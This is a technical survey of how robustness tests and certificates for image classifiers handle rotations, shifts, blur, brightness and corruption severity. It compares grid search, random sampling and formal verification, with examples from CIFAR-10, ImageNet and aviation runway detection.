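| 2 pixels | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 100% | 79% | 71% |
| 8 pixels | 100% | 94% | 92% |

Fine texture therefore fades and returns with every pixel of movement, while larger shapes hardly change. If a classifier depends on fine texture, its margin may dip around every half-pixel position.

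The choice of grid determines which of these blurs a test includes. The usual 775-point CIFAR-10 grid includes shifts of 1.5 pixels, which produce the strongest blur. The finer 7,500-point grid has 10 evenly spaced shift values, all of them either whole-pixel shifts or a third of a pixel away from one, so it includes no half-pixel shifts. When the angle is zero, an image that fails only under the strongest blur can therefore fail on the 775-point grid and pass on the 7,500-point one. The drop between the two grids does not reveal such images.

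The usual grid leaves a bigger gap on ImageNet, where its shifts are multiples of 12 pixels. The later test of vision transformers used multiples of 4, so neither grid includes a fractional shift. Rotation does put pixels at fractional positions, but moving the rotated picture by a whole number of pixels doesn't change how the renderer blends them. The usual grid's 775 pictures are therefore only 31 different renderings, one for each angle, moved around the frame and cropped at its edges. On CIFAR-10, half-pixel shifts raise this number to 124, because each angle comes with four combinations of whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts.

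Yang and colleagues showed how strongly rendering alone can affect accuracy. They trained one network to estimate how far a picture had been rotated and shifted, and a second to classify the picture after the movement was undone. In one version, the program undid the movement by transforming the already moved picture, so the picture was rendered twice. In the other, it subtracted the estimate from the true movement and applied the remainder to the original, rendering it only once. The object ends up in the same position either way, but on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid was 83.05% with one rendering and 44.88% with two. On SVHN, it was 90.95% and 64.91%.

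The second rendering adds blur, but it also adds more black padding and loses parts of the picture that had left the frame. Yang and colleagues mainly blame the padding, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The single-rendering version also can't be used as a real defence, because it needs the original picture and the true movement.

### Layers that skip positions

Whole-pixel shifts leave the picture sharp, so blur can't explain why they change a classifier's answer. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace much of the problem to strides. A layer with a stride of 2 calculates its output only at every second position, which saves computation but makes the result depend on whether a feature falls on an even or an odd pixel.

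Suppose a filter responds to a cat's ear with a value of 9 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else. The layer keeps only positions 0, 2 and 4, and the network adds up the values there. If the ear moves by one pixel, the 9 lands on position 3 and is dropped, so the total falls from 9 to 0. A broader filter that responds with 3, 6 and 3 at positions 1, 2 and 3 gives a total of 6 both before and after the same shift.

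| Filter | Total with no shift | Total after half a pixel | Total after one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Broad: 3, 6, 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The individual values still change with the broad filter, but their total doesn't. Azulay and Weiss prove the general rule. Let r(x) be the response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the layer keeps. If one can reconstruct the full response from the kept values with fixed weights B, then

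$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i) = K\sum_i r(x_i),$$

where K is the same for every kept position. The total over the kept positions is then always the same fraction of the full total, which a shift doesn't change as long as the feature stays in the frame. By the sampling theorem, the reconstruction works only if the layer keeps at least two positions per cycle of the fastest variation in the response. The narrow filter varies too fast for this, an error known as aliasing.

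Strides also multiply across layers. Azulay and Weiss give a combined factor of 60 for the image classifier InceptionResNetV2, so its output is guaranteed not to change only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in both directions. That covers one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts. When they trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers.

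Two tests measured the effect on complete networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One took a random crop of each picture and moved it diagonally by one pixel. The other shrank the picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Among the five networks with detailed figures, the crop test changed 5% to 14% of the answers, and the black-background test changed 11% to 29%. These rates are for a single fixed movement, without a search for the worst shift.

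The lower rates for crops fit their second explanation, that training on shifted images makes a network robust to shifts mainly in pictures like its training images. Small pictures on a black background are unusual in the training data. The rates also vary between versions of the same design. One ResNet50's prediction changed for 6% of the crops, and another's for 14%.

A changed answer isn't always a failure, because the network may have been wrong before the shift and right after it. The answers for some images must also switch back and forth repeatedly, so one can't estimate how many failures a grid misses by adding up the rates over many steps. But the measurements show that a shift of a single pixel can change the answer, and the usual ImageNet grid skips 11 whole-pixel positions between neighbouring shifts. It tests 25 of the 2,401 whole-pixel shifts in its range.

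Those 25 shifts are also unusually easy. They are multiples of 12 pixels, and therefore of 4, so the outputs of the first two layers with a stride of 2 move by a whole number of steps. Without rotation, the grid doesn't test for any aliasing these two layers cause on odd shifts. The 4-pixel grid has the same weakness, even though it has more points.

Newer networks are still sensitive to such small steps, as Shifman and Weiss found by testing DINOv2 with one-pixel shifts. The half-pixel test by Michaeli and Soudry remains the source of the clearest count of failures between whole-pixel grid points.

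A tester can reduce this blind spot without adding points by choosing shifts that are not all multiples of the same number. Replacing −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 with −24, −11.5, 0, 13 and 24 adds a half-pixel shift and an odd-numbered one, and the largest step grows only from 12 pixels to 13.

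## Brightness, contrast and corruption severity

Because brightness changes, blur and haze range from mild to strong, a tester could try only the strongest setting and, if the classifier is right there, assume it is right at all milder ones. This shortcut works only if failures are *monotonic*, meaning that a classifier that fails on an image at one level also fails on it at every higher level.

Haze is the simplest case. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, imitate it by blending every pixel x with a haze colour C:

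$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C,$$

where ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but haze). If a classifier's scores were linear functions of the pixels, its margin against each wrong class would follow a straight line as ε grows. A line that starts above zero can cross zero only once, so an image that failed at some level would stay wrong from there on. The hidden layers of a neural network bend these lines, so its margin can drop below zero and recover.

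The strongest setting can also be uninformative. At full haze (ε = 1), every picture is the same plain colour. Paterson and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on seven kinds of speed-limit sign, and both assigned the plain colour to the same class. Every sign of that class therefore passes at full haze and every other sign fails, regardless of how the networks perform at lower haze levels. *SwordBench* (2026) similarly leaves out the highest of five corruption levels because it often hides the object altogether.

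### Failures with and without a threshold

Pei and colleagues plotted which blur and brightness settings changed MobileNet's prediction. With averaging blur, which replaces each pixel with the mean of a square window, the failures mostly began once the window was wider than 6 pixels. The failing brightness levels showed no clear pattern. Each plot covers only one photograph, so the plots don't show how common either result is.

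VeriVis also counted the settings at which each of six ImageNet classifiers' predictions changed. The table gives averages over ten images. Brightness varies by up to 100 levels in either direction, and the contrast factor ranges from 0.5 to 2.

| Classifier | Failing brightness levels (of 200) | Failing contrast settings (of 32,512) | Failing blur windows (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 39.4 | 5,359 | 5.0 |
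| VGG-19 | 42.3 | 3,496 | 2.5 |
| MobileNet | 23.2 | 5,208 | 3.7 |
| Xception | 21.6 | 3,219 | 1.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 39.0 | 6,725 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 8,596 | 6.0 |

Between 11% and 22% of the brightness levels failed. If a fifth of the levels fail on an image and the failing levels are scattered at random, a test of five levels misses all of them about one time in three. If the failing levels instead form one block at the dark end, a single test there finds the block.

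Checking every level takes little time, so the tester doesn't have to guess which case applies. On a laptop with a 2016 graphics card, VeriVis took 5 seconds to run VGG-19 on all the brightness levels of one photograph, and just under four minutes for all the contrast settings.

Gradient search is a poor substitute for grid search. On brightness, Pei and colleagues found 64.8 times as many failing levels with grid search as with gradient search. If that figure comes from one of the six classifiers in the table, which failed at 43 levels at most, gradient search found fewer than 0.7 failing levels per image, so it must have found none on some images. But Pei and colleagues also tested steering networks, one of which failed at 89.7 levels on average. If the figure comes from that network, gradient search found about 1.4 failing levels per image, which could be enough to include at least one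 for every fragile image.

### Severity in recent models

Newer models also sometimes become more accurate as corruption gets more severe. Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models on 42 kinds of corruption at low, medium and high severity. On MMBench, accuracy rose at least once as severity increased in 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder exam-style questions, it did so in 56.1%.

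Many of these reversals are probably noise. A difference of one question is enough to count as a reversal, and the tests used only 869 and 532 questions. The models also answered just 31% to 42% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly on clean images, which left less room for the corruptions to lower their accuracy.

Some reversals are too large to be explained this way. The table shows the average drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for two model families.

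| Corruption | Models | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | Qwen3-VL | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Glass blur | InternVL3.5 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Solarising | Qwen3-VL | 5.47 | 5.00 | 9.03 |
| Solarising | InternVL3.5 | 6.88 | 6.68 | 12.93 |
| JPEG compression | Qwen3-VL | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| JPEG compression | InternVL3.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

Glass blur imitates frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels and blurring the result. It did the most harm at its lowest level, so testing only the highest level would have underestimated the damage. This is likely because only the width of the blur increases from level to level, and a wider blur hides the jagged edges that the swapping creates. Solarising turns every pixel brighter than a threshold into its negative. It did more harm at the low level than at the medium level, but the difference was only a few questions and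 could be chance. JPEG compression did the most harm at its highest level, at least on average.

The average error rate can rise smoothly with severity even when individual answers don't get steadily worse. At high severity, an average of 6.3% of MMBench questions went from right to wrong and 1.8% went from wrong to right. The models got about 12% of the questions wrong on clean images, so strong corruption turned roughly one in seven of these errors into a correct answer. Because the questions are multiple-choice, many of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a tester who tried only the strongest level would still count them as passes.

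*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same two-way effect. As severity increased, corruption did more damage to answers that had been right, but it also moved some wrong answers further towards the correct option. The paper interprets this as unstable prediction rather than robustness.

### What five levels measure

Most severity tests follow ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. For each corruption c, they add up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline:

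$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended it to measure average performance under corruptions that occur in practice, as opposed to worst-case performance against changes tailored to the classifier.

The score therefore says little about how many images a classifier gets right at all five levels. Suppose the error rates are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which makes an average accuracy of 80%. If failures are monotonic, the images that fail at one level fail again at the next, and 70% of the images pass every level. If each level fools a different set of images, none do. In general, the share A that passes every level satisfies

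$$1-\sum_s E_s \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1-\max_s E_s.$$

Robust accuracy over the whole range can't exceed the upper limit either, since any failures between levels can only lower it. A benchmark can find A itself by recording which images fail at each level, which requires no extra runs of the classifier.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which changes an image gradually over more than 30 frames, for example by making it steadily brighter. The score is the rate at which a model's answer changes between consecutive frames. Switching back and forth raises the score, but it is again an average, so it doesn't show how many images fail at least once.

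### Sampling severity continuously

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with settings drawn at random from the whole range. They also measured severity by the corruption's effect on each image, because the same increase in brightness can make objects easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one. They calculated this effect with a standard measure of image quality, on a scale from 0 for an unchanged image to 1 for an image with no visible information left.

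They divided the scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 test images. ImageNet-C covered between 33% and 59% of the scale for the nine corruptions they compared.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Continuous sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
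| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

The gaps changed some rankings. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images in the milder half of the scale. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C, but one was clearly better over the full range. Another pair of networks swapped ranks.

Fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 continuously sampled images raised its average accuracy under glass blur from 46.8% to 64.7%. Training on five fixed levels of glass blur might have helped as much, so this result doesn't show that continuous sampling caused the gain.

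Shen and colleagues' results show that testing five severity levels can give a biased average, but not how many individual failures those levels miss. Their score is also an average, and the curve they fit to the results can only fall as severity rises, so it smooths away any range where accuracy drops and then recovers.

The meaning of a severity level also depends on the benchmark. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests how well detectors find people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, checks that each corruption changes a measurable property of the image steadily from level to level. Eight of its nine corruptions pass this check directly. But at the highest level, one detector found 39.1% of the people in smoky haze and only 5.8% in dusty haze, although the two have nearly the same effect on contrast.

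### Random patterns beside the dial

A fine grid of severities can come close to the worst case only if nothing but severity varies. That is true of six of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions: brightness, contrast, defocus blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. JPEG quality is usually a whole number from 1 to 100, so a hundred tests cover it completely. An 8-bit brightness change also has few enough settings to test them all. Defocus width can vary continuously, but a tester can search a single parameter very finely. Motion blur has a second parameter, direction.

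The other eight also draw something at random. Noise changes every pixel separately, glass blur swaps randomly chosen pixels, and elastic distortion moves each part of the image randomly. Snow, frost and fog use a random pattern, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that each fog cloud is unique to its image. Gaussian noise on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph uses 150,528 random numbers besides the severity. A grid with a thousand severities and one random draw at each tests only a thousand of the possible patterns.

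The pattern of a corruption can matter more than its severity. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, searched for harmful weather instead of generating it at random. For snow, they used gradients to adjust the brightness and direction of the flakes. For fog, they adjusted the numbers that a standard cloud-drawing algorithm normally takes from a random generator. In their example images, random fog and snow barely affected the classifier, while the optimised versions led to confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones. Kang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

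Fixing the random seed makes a test repeatable but doesn't search over the possible random patterns. *AegisBench* calculates its seed from the image, the corruption and the severity, so anyone can recreate the same pictures. Saxena and colleagues use one fixed seed per image, and they argue that reversals in severity therefore reflect the model rather than chance. The reversals do occur on those pictures, but for corruptions with a random pattern, another seed might remove some reversals and create others.

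Pei and colleagues avoided the problem by using one fixed fog mask and varying only how much they smoothed it. VeriVis could then try every smoothing setting, and it found hundreds of failures across MobileNet, Google's image-recognition service and a steering network. Passing would prove an image safe only for that mask.

For natural weather, it may be enough for a tester to know how the classifier handles typical patterns. If it classifies an image correctly under 60 independently drawn snow patterns at one severity, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such patterns would fool it on that image. This test doesn't measure how the classifier handles the worst pattern. For Gaussian noise, looking for the worst case makes sense only if the noise is limited, because unlimited noise has some chance, however tiny, of turning the image into any other picture.

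### Certificates for brightness, contrast and blur

When severity is the only parameter, certified accuracy can come very close to accuracy under attack. The vote that *TSS* uses to certify brightness also works for Gaussian blur, because two blurs in a row equal one blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. The table shows the lowest accuracy of an ordinary network and of the smoothed classifier under any of the attacks in *TSS*, along with the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy.

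| Change | Dataset | Ordinary, under attack | Smoothed, under attack | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 42.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Blur radius up to 4 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| Blur radius up to 6 pixels | ImageNet | 8.2% | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
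| Contrast and brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

With 500 test images, the gap for brightness alone is one image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, so brightness attacks on this smoothed classifier miss almost no failures. When contrast and brightness vary together, the gap widens to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on ImageNet.

For the ordinary networks, adding a second parameter made the search harder. With brightness alone on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.4% under random draws and 42.6% under attacks that adapt to the classifier. With contrast and brightness together, it was 21.0% under random draws and 9.6% under the adaptive attacks, so the random draws missed a failure for more than half of the images they left correctly classified. These accuracies may be lower than they would be in practice, because pixel values were not cut off at black and white and could fall outside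 the range used in training.

Methods that enclose the transformed images have done worse on these changes. *TSS* reports that DeepG proved none of the CIFAR-10 images safe for contrast and brightness changes of up to 30%. Mohapatra and colleagues' method proved at most 74% of MNIST images safe when contrast could vary by only 5% and brightness by 50%.

Paterson and colleagues obtained exact results for haze on an ordinary network without smoothing it. They used the verifier Marabou, which treats the haze level ε as an unknown between 0 and some limit p, and either finds a level at which the network fails or proves that there is none. This can be exact because haze moves the image along a straight line, and the margin of such a network along that line consists of a finite number of straight pieces.

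They also ran a much faster binary search for the level at which failures begin. It tries ε = 0.5 first, moves up if the network's answer is right and down if it is wrong, and reaches a precision of 0.002 after nine tests. The search is reliable only if a network that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. If a network fails between 0.2 and 0.3 and again above 0.8, its answers at 0.5 and 0.75 are right, so the search moves up and reports a threshold of 0.8. The verifier covers the whole range from zero and would report 0.2.

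The two methods agreed on all 30 images that Paterson and colleagues checked, so none of those images had a failure below the threshold that the binary search found. Even if the images were a random sample, 30 agreements would be consistent with the methods disagreeing on up to about one image in ten. The images all came from one class of sign, and the two networks were small, with accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7% on clean images.

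On one image, both networks tolerated equally small changes when each pixel was altered independently, but one tolerated haze up to a level of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

A similar proof should be possible for contrast. Paterson and colleagues' contrast formula multiplies each pixel's distance from mid-grey by 1/(1 − ε) and clips the result at black and white. If the tester uses this factor as the parameter instead of ε, each pixel's value is again a piecewise linear function of the parameter, with only a few pieces. Gaussian blur is harder because its weights are nonlinear functions of the blur width. Paterson and colleagues report tests but no proofs for contrast and blur.

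## When a certificate is needed instead of a grid

For a single parameter such as brightness, a tester can try every possible setting in a few seconds. For rotations and shifts, a full answer can take from a second to more than an hour per image. Whether a certificate is worth that time depends on how much the failures that a grid misses would matter.

### Time per image

The table lists published running times. Wang and colleagues measured GeoRobust and quoted the figure for *TSS*. Cohen and colleagues measured DeepG and their own Super-DeepG.

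| Method | Movements covered | Network and pictures | Hardware | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriVis | Every distinct rotation within 2° | VGG-19, ImageNet | Laptop, GTX 1070 | 714.5 |
| GeoRobust | One to four parameters | ResNet50, ImageNet | RTX 3090 | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| *TSS* | One parameter | ResNet50, ImageNet | Not given with the figure | 1,201 |
| DeepG | Rotation up to 10° | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 20-core Xeon, no graphics card | 2,390 |
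| Super-DeepG | Rotation up to 10° | Same network, CIFAR-10 | Tesla V100 | 1.9 |
| Super-DeepG | Rotation up to 5° | Larger network, Tiny ImageNet | Tesla V100 | 3.7 |
| Durand and colleagues | One camera movement | Competition network, CIFAR-10 | Laptop, RTX 2000 | 1,900 |
| Durand and colleagues | One camera movement | Competition network, traffic signs | Laptop, RTX 2000 | 5,616 |

The rows differ in hardware, range and kind of answer, so only large differences between them are meaningful. GeoRobust, for instance, is fast partly because it doesn't produce a proof. The *TSS* figure is for a single-parameter change that Wang and colleagues don't name, and rotation took *TSS* about twice as long.

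The usual 775-point grid is one of the faster methods. With four parameters, GeoRobust runs about 1,300 tests in 4.5 seconds, or one every 3.5 milliseconds. At that speed, the grid would take about 2.7 seconds per picture, or 23 minutes for 500 ImageNet pictures. *TSS* takes 1,201 seconds per picture, so it would need about a week for the same 500.

For a small network and one parameter, however, a proof now takes about as long as a grid search. DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 65 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, but DeepG took 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG took two seconds. Hardware accounts for part of the difference, and Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG ran more slowly for them than in its original tests.

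The slowest step also varies from case to case. In the camera tests by Durand and colleagues, computing the bounds on the pixels took 98% of the time for CIFAR-10 pictures, while analysing the network took 95% of the time for traffic signs. A faster way to compute the pixel bounds would therefore help a lot with the CIFAR-10 pictures but hardly at all with the traffic signs.

### Why a grid is too slow for training

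A tester runs a grid search once, on a finished network. During training, each update may change which transformation is worst for an image, so the search has to be repeated every time the image is used. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a grid search would multiply training time by roughly the number of grid points, which can easily be 100 or 1,000.

Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 steps on 64 images at a time, or 5.12 million images counting repeats. Trying 775 settings for each image would take almost 4 billion runs of the network, 512 times as many as a grid test of the 10,000 test images.

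Training on the worst of ten random movements takes far less computation than training on the worst of a 775-point grid. Ordinary training runs the network forward once to get an answer and backward once to update it. The worst-of-ten method needs ten forward runs and one backward run. If all runs take equally long, it takes 5.5 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factor of six that Engstrom and colleagues report. By the same calculation, training with the grid would take 388 times as long.

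Yang and colleagues found that going from ten to twenty movements made training take about three times as long and improved grid accuracy only slightly. Adding a penalty for changing the output gave a larger gain for the extra computation. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 58.29% to 73.50% when training on one random movement per image. The worst-of-ten method without a penalty reached 71.17%.

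The gradient search is a poor test because it can miss a failure that exists, but it still proved useful in training, which only requires difficult examples. Five gradient steps per image, combined with a penalty, gave the best grid accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 comparison.

### What 775 random tests prove

One response to off-grid failures is that very narrow ones hardly matter. If a classifier fails only between 17.30 and 17.35 degrees, a camera that tilts at random will seldom stop at an angle in that range. On this view, a tester should measure the share of settings that fail without worrying about whether it is exactly zero.

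Random tests can put a limit on this share. Suppose a classifier fails on an image at a share p of all settings. A randomly chosen setting passes with probability 1 − p, and 775 independent ones all pass with probability (1 − p)⁷⁷⁵. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/775} \approx 0.00386.$$

If 775 tests find no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.39% of the possible transformations fail, because a larger share would give that result less than one time in twenty. If only the angle varies, over a range of 60 degrees, that share is less than a quarter of a degree in total.

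This limit applies to one image. To make the same statement about all 10,000 images in a test set at once, still with 95% confidence, the tester has to allow for being unlucky on any of them, which raises the limit to about 1.6% for each image.

The calculation doesn't work for the 775 points of a grid, because they aren't chosen at random. Suppose a grid tests every even-numbered angle, and the classifier is wrong whenever the angle is more than 0.1 degrees from an even number. The classifier would pass every test despite being wrong at 90% of angles. Real classifiers are unlikely to be this extreme, but the vision transformer built to ignore whole-pixel shifts did have failures that a whole-pixel grid missed.

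Moving the whole grid by a random amount doesn't fix the argument. In this example, the moved grid still passes one time in ten, because all its points move together and so count as a single random draw.

A better method is to divide the parameter space into 775 equal boxes and draw one random setting in each, independently of the others. If pᵢ is the failing share of box i, all the tests pass with probability

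$$\prod_{i=1}^{775}(1-p_i) \;\le\; (1-p)^{775},$$

since a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The limit of 0.39% still holds, and the tests cover the space almost as evenly as a grid. This costs no more than the usual test.

### The failing share as the right quantity

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, argue that robustness claims should be about this share. They call a classifier probabilistically robust on an image if, at a chosen confidence level, it fails at less than a tolerated share of settings. Their main reason is that no real system is free of risk. They quote ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards, on the risks that remain after every protective measure, and they compare a classifier to a wireless network that is allowed to lose an occasional message. The approach is also practical because it needs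 only the classifier's outputs and works for networks of any size.

Their method draws random settings until the estimated share is precise enough. If the tester fixes the number of draws n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that with confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is off by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 775 draws and 95% confidence, this allowance is 4.9 percentage points, much looser than 0.39% because it must hold for any failing share, including shares near one half, where estimates vary most. The formula doesn't cover a tester who checks the result after every draw and stops as soon as it looks good. *PRoA* therefore uses a wider allowance that holds whenever the tester stops, which is eight or nine points at 775 draws.

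The test is stricter than it needs to be, so the method can overstate the share of settings that fail. A setting passes only if no class score changes by as much as half the gap between the top two. If the scores are 60% for cat and 30% for dog, the allowed change is 15 points. A rotation that raises the cat score to 80% then counts as a failure, even though cat is the right answer.

Later work applies the same idea to training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, which takes considerably less computation than worst-case training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared such methods across 229 trained networks. Worst-case training usually improved both the worst case and the failing share. Methods aimed only at the failing share kept ordinary accuracy higher but improved the worst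 case less. These results are for changes to individual pixels and may not carry over to rotations, but they suggest that a low failing share should not be taken as evidence of a good worst case.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) links the worst case to security, where someone is trying to cause a failure, and the failing share to safety and reliability, where the aim is to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Of the 15 papers Zhao lists on measuring the failing share, only two deal with changes such as rotation and shifts.

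### When a small share is still too much

An attacker who controls the dial can keep trying settings until the classifier fails. If it fails at 0.39% of settings, random guessing finds a failure after about 260 tries on average, which takes less than a second at 3.5 milliseconds per try. If it fails at one in a million, the search takes about an hour on average. An attacker who can see the scores can also focus on low-margin settings and may need far fewer tries.

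Long use has a similar effect without any attacker. Suppose a camera takes a picture every minute, each at an independent random setting. If 0.39% of settings fail, it produces about 2,000 wrong answers a year. If one in a million fail, a single camera produces a wrong answer about once every two years, but a fleet of 1,000 produces more than 500 a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A system that combines many frames may not be affected by one bad frame.

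Real settings are also rarely independent or evenly spread. A camera mounted at a tilt of 17.32 degrees takes every picture at that angle, so a failure between 17.30 and 17.35 degrees may affect every picture it takes of the same object. The share of settings that fail depends on the assumed distribution of settings, and a uniform distribution is convenient but may not match how people use the camera.

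Showing that fewer than one setting in a million fails takes about 3 million random tests per image, all without a failure. Zhao describes methods that estimate rare failures in stages. Suppose a tenth of all settings have a margin below 2, a tenth of those have a margin below 1, and a tenth of those fail. The failing share is then 0.1%, and each of the three tenths is easy to measure. But such methods search for low margins near those they have already found, so, like a grid, they can miss a narrow failing region surrounded by high margins.

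### Two runway projects

Aviation is one field where developers want more than a low failure rate. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, built Super-DeepG with the aim of verifying networks that find the runway during landing. They plan to use LARD, a collection of images of runways as seen from an approaching aircraft.

So far, Super-DeepG has results only for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and none for a runway network. It currently handles only classifiers, which choose from a list of classes, while a runway detector has to give the position of the runway in the picture. Extending it to detectors is difficult because the correct position moves when the picture rotates.

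Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, tested a network trained on LARD. The network has a simpler task, detecting whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach or go around for another attempt. They certified the network on 16% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% for camera rotations of up to 1 degree.

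These ranges are very small for an aircraft, which moves much more than 10 centimetres between two frames of an ordinary video. As with the traffic signs, the network may still be correct on the images without proofs. Durand and colleagues trained it without trying to make it robust, and they suggest robust training as the next step. Testing a grid of camera positions on those images would show how often the network actually fails. If it failed on most of them, a better proof method wouldn't help.

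In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine-learning applications. Durand and colleagues say they followed the recommendations in both when they chose a low-criticality task. They also argue that vision networks in regulated industries need formal guarantees under foreseeable conditions, but this is their own position and doesn't establish that either agency demands a mathematical proof.

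Engineering standards usually limit how often a whole system may fail. Zhao cites IEC 61508, for safety-related electronic systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, and says such standards tie the acceptable risk to how critical the system is. The rate may be measured in failures per hour for software that flies an aircraft, or failures per use for an emergency shutdown. Neither certified accuracy nor a failing share converts directly into such a rate, because the rate also depends on backup systems, human supervision and the conditions of use. Zhao describes how to make this conversion rigorously as an open research question.

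### Ranking two models

A grid is usually enough to decide which of two models is more robust. Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid, and every network's accuracy fell, but within each dataset the drops for different training methods differed by at most 1.14 points. A difference of several points between two similarly trained networks is therefore unlikely to reverse on a finer grid. On CIFAR-10, adding one kind of penalty to worst-of-ten training raised grid accuracy from 71.17% to 77.47%, a large enough difference to rank the two methods safely. Another kind of penalty reached 77.06%, which is too close to 77.47% for the grid to show which penalty is better.

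A comparison of two models must use the same grid and renderer for both. If one model's architecture treats whole-pixel shifts specially, the grid should also include fractional shifts, or it will favour that model.

Certified accuracy can be a worse basis than grid search for ranking networks, because it partly measures how well a network suits the verifier. On CIFAR-10, the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) gives a certified accuracy of 63% for the network trained for FGV and 23% for DeepG's network. With Super-DeepG as the verifier, the two networks' certified accuracies are about equal.

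### Reporting robust accuracy

A grid search alone gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Where a proof is feasible, the best report also gives a certified lower limit. For digits slanted by up to 2%, Super-DeepG certified all 100 test images in less than a tenth of a second each, so the network's robust accuracy on those images is exactly 100%. For CIFAR-10 pictures scaled by up to 1%, the network classified 79 of 100 untouched images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 75. Robust accuracy on those images is therefore between 75% and 79%, and a grid search could lower the upper limit by finding failures among the four images that were classified correctly but not certified.

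For joint rotations and shifts, or for a large ImageNet network, it is often not possible to certify a useful lower limit on worst-case accuracy. The report should then label the result a grid accuracy and state the grid, interpolation and padding used. A second, nested grid gives readers some idea of how much the first one missed. Testing one random setting in each box of the grid would also give an upper limit on the share of settings that fail for each image that passes.

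### Defending against an adversary

When an attacker can choose the transformation, a grid search that finds no failures is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker can search a finer grid. A developer should first attack the classifier with a search that adapts to its scores, such as GeoRobust. Any failure this finds shows that the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, only a certificate can rule out a successful attack within the allowed range. The certificate has to apply to the classifier as deployed, which for smoothing means the smoothed classifier's vote.

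The certificate also covers only the movements it lists. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to pixel changes and resistance to rotations and shifts are largely separate, and that combining both kinds of attack does more damage than using either alone. GeoRobust's benchmark is consistent with that separation. Under rotation, shifts and scaling, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 kept 28.2% accuracy and a version trained to resist pixel attacks kept 30.6%, a difference that could be chance with 500 images. A certificate against rotation therefore doesn't protect a system whose attacker can also edit pixels.

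Where certified accuracy is low, as in the 30.4% that *TSS* reached for ImageNet rotations, most images have no guarantee. It may then be more effective to limit the attacker's ability to choose the transformation, for example by fixing the camera in place or limiting how many pictures one user can submit.

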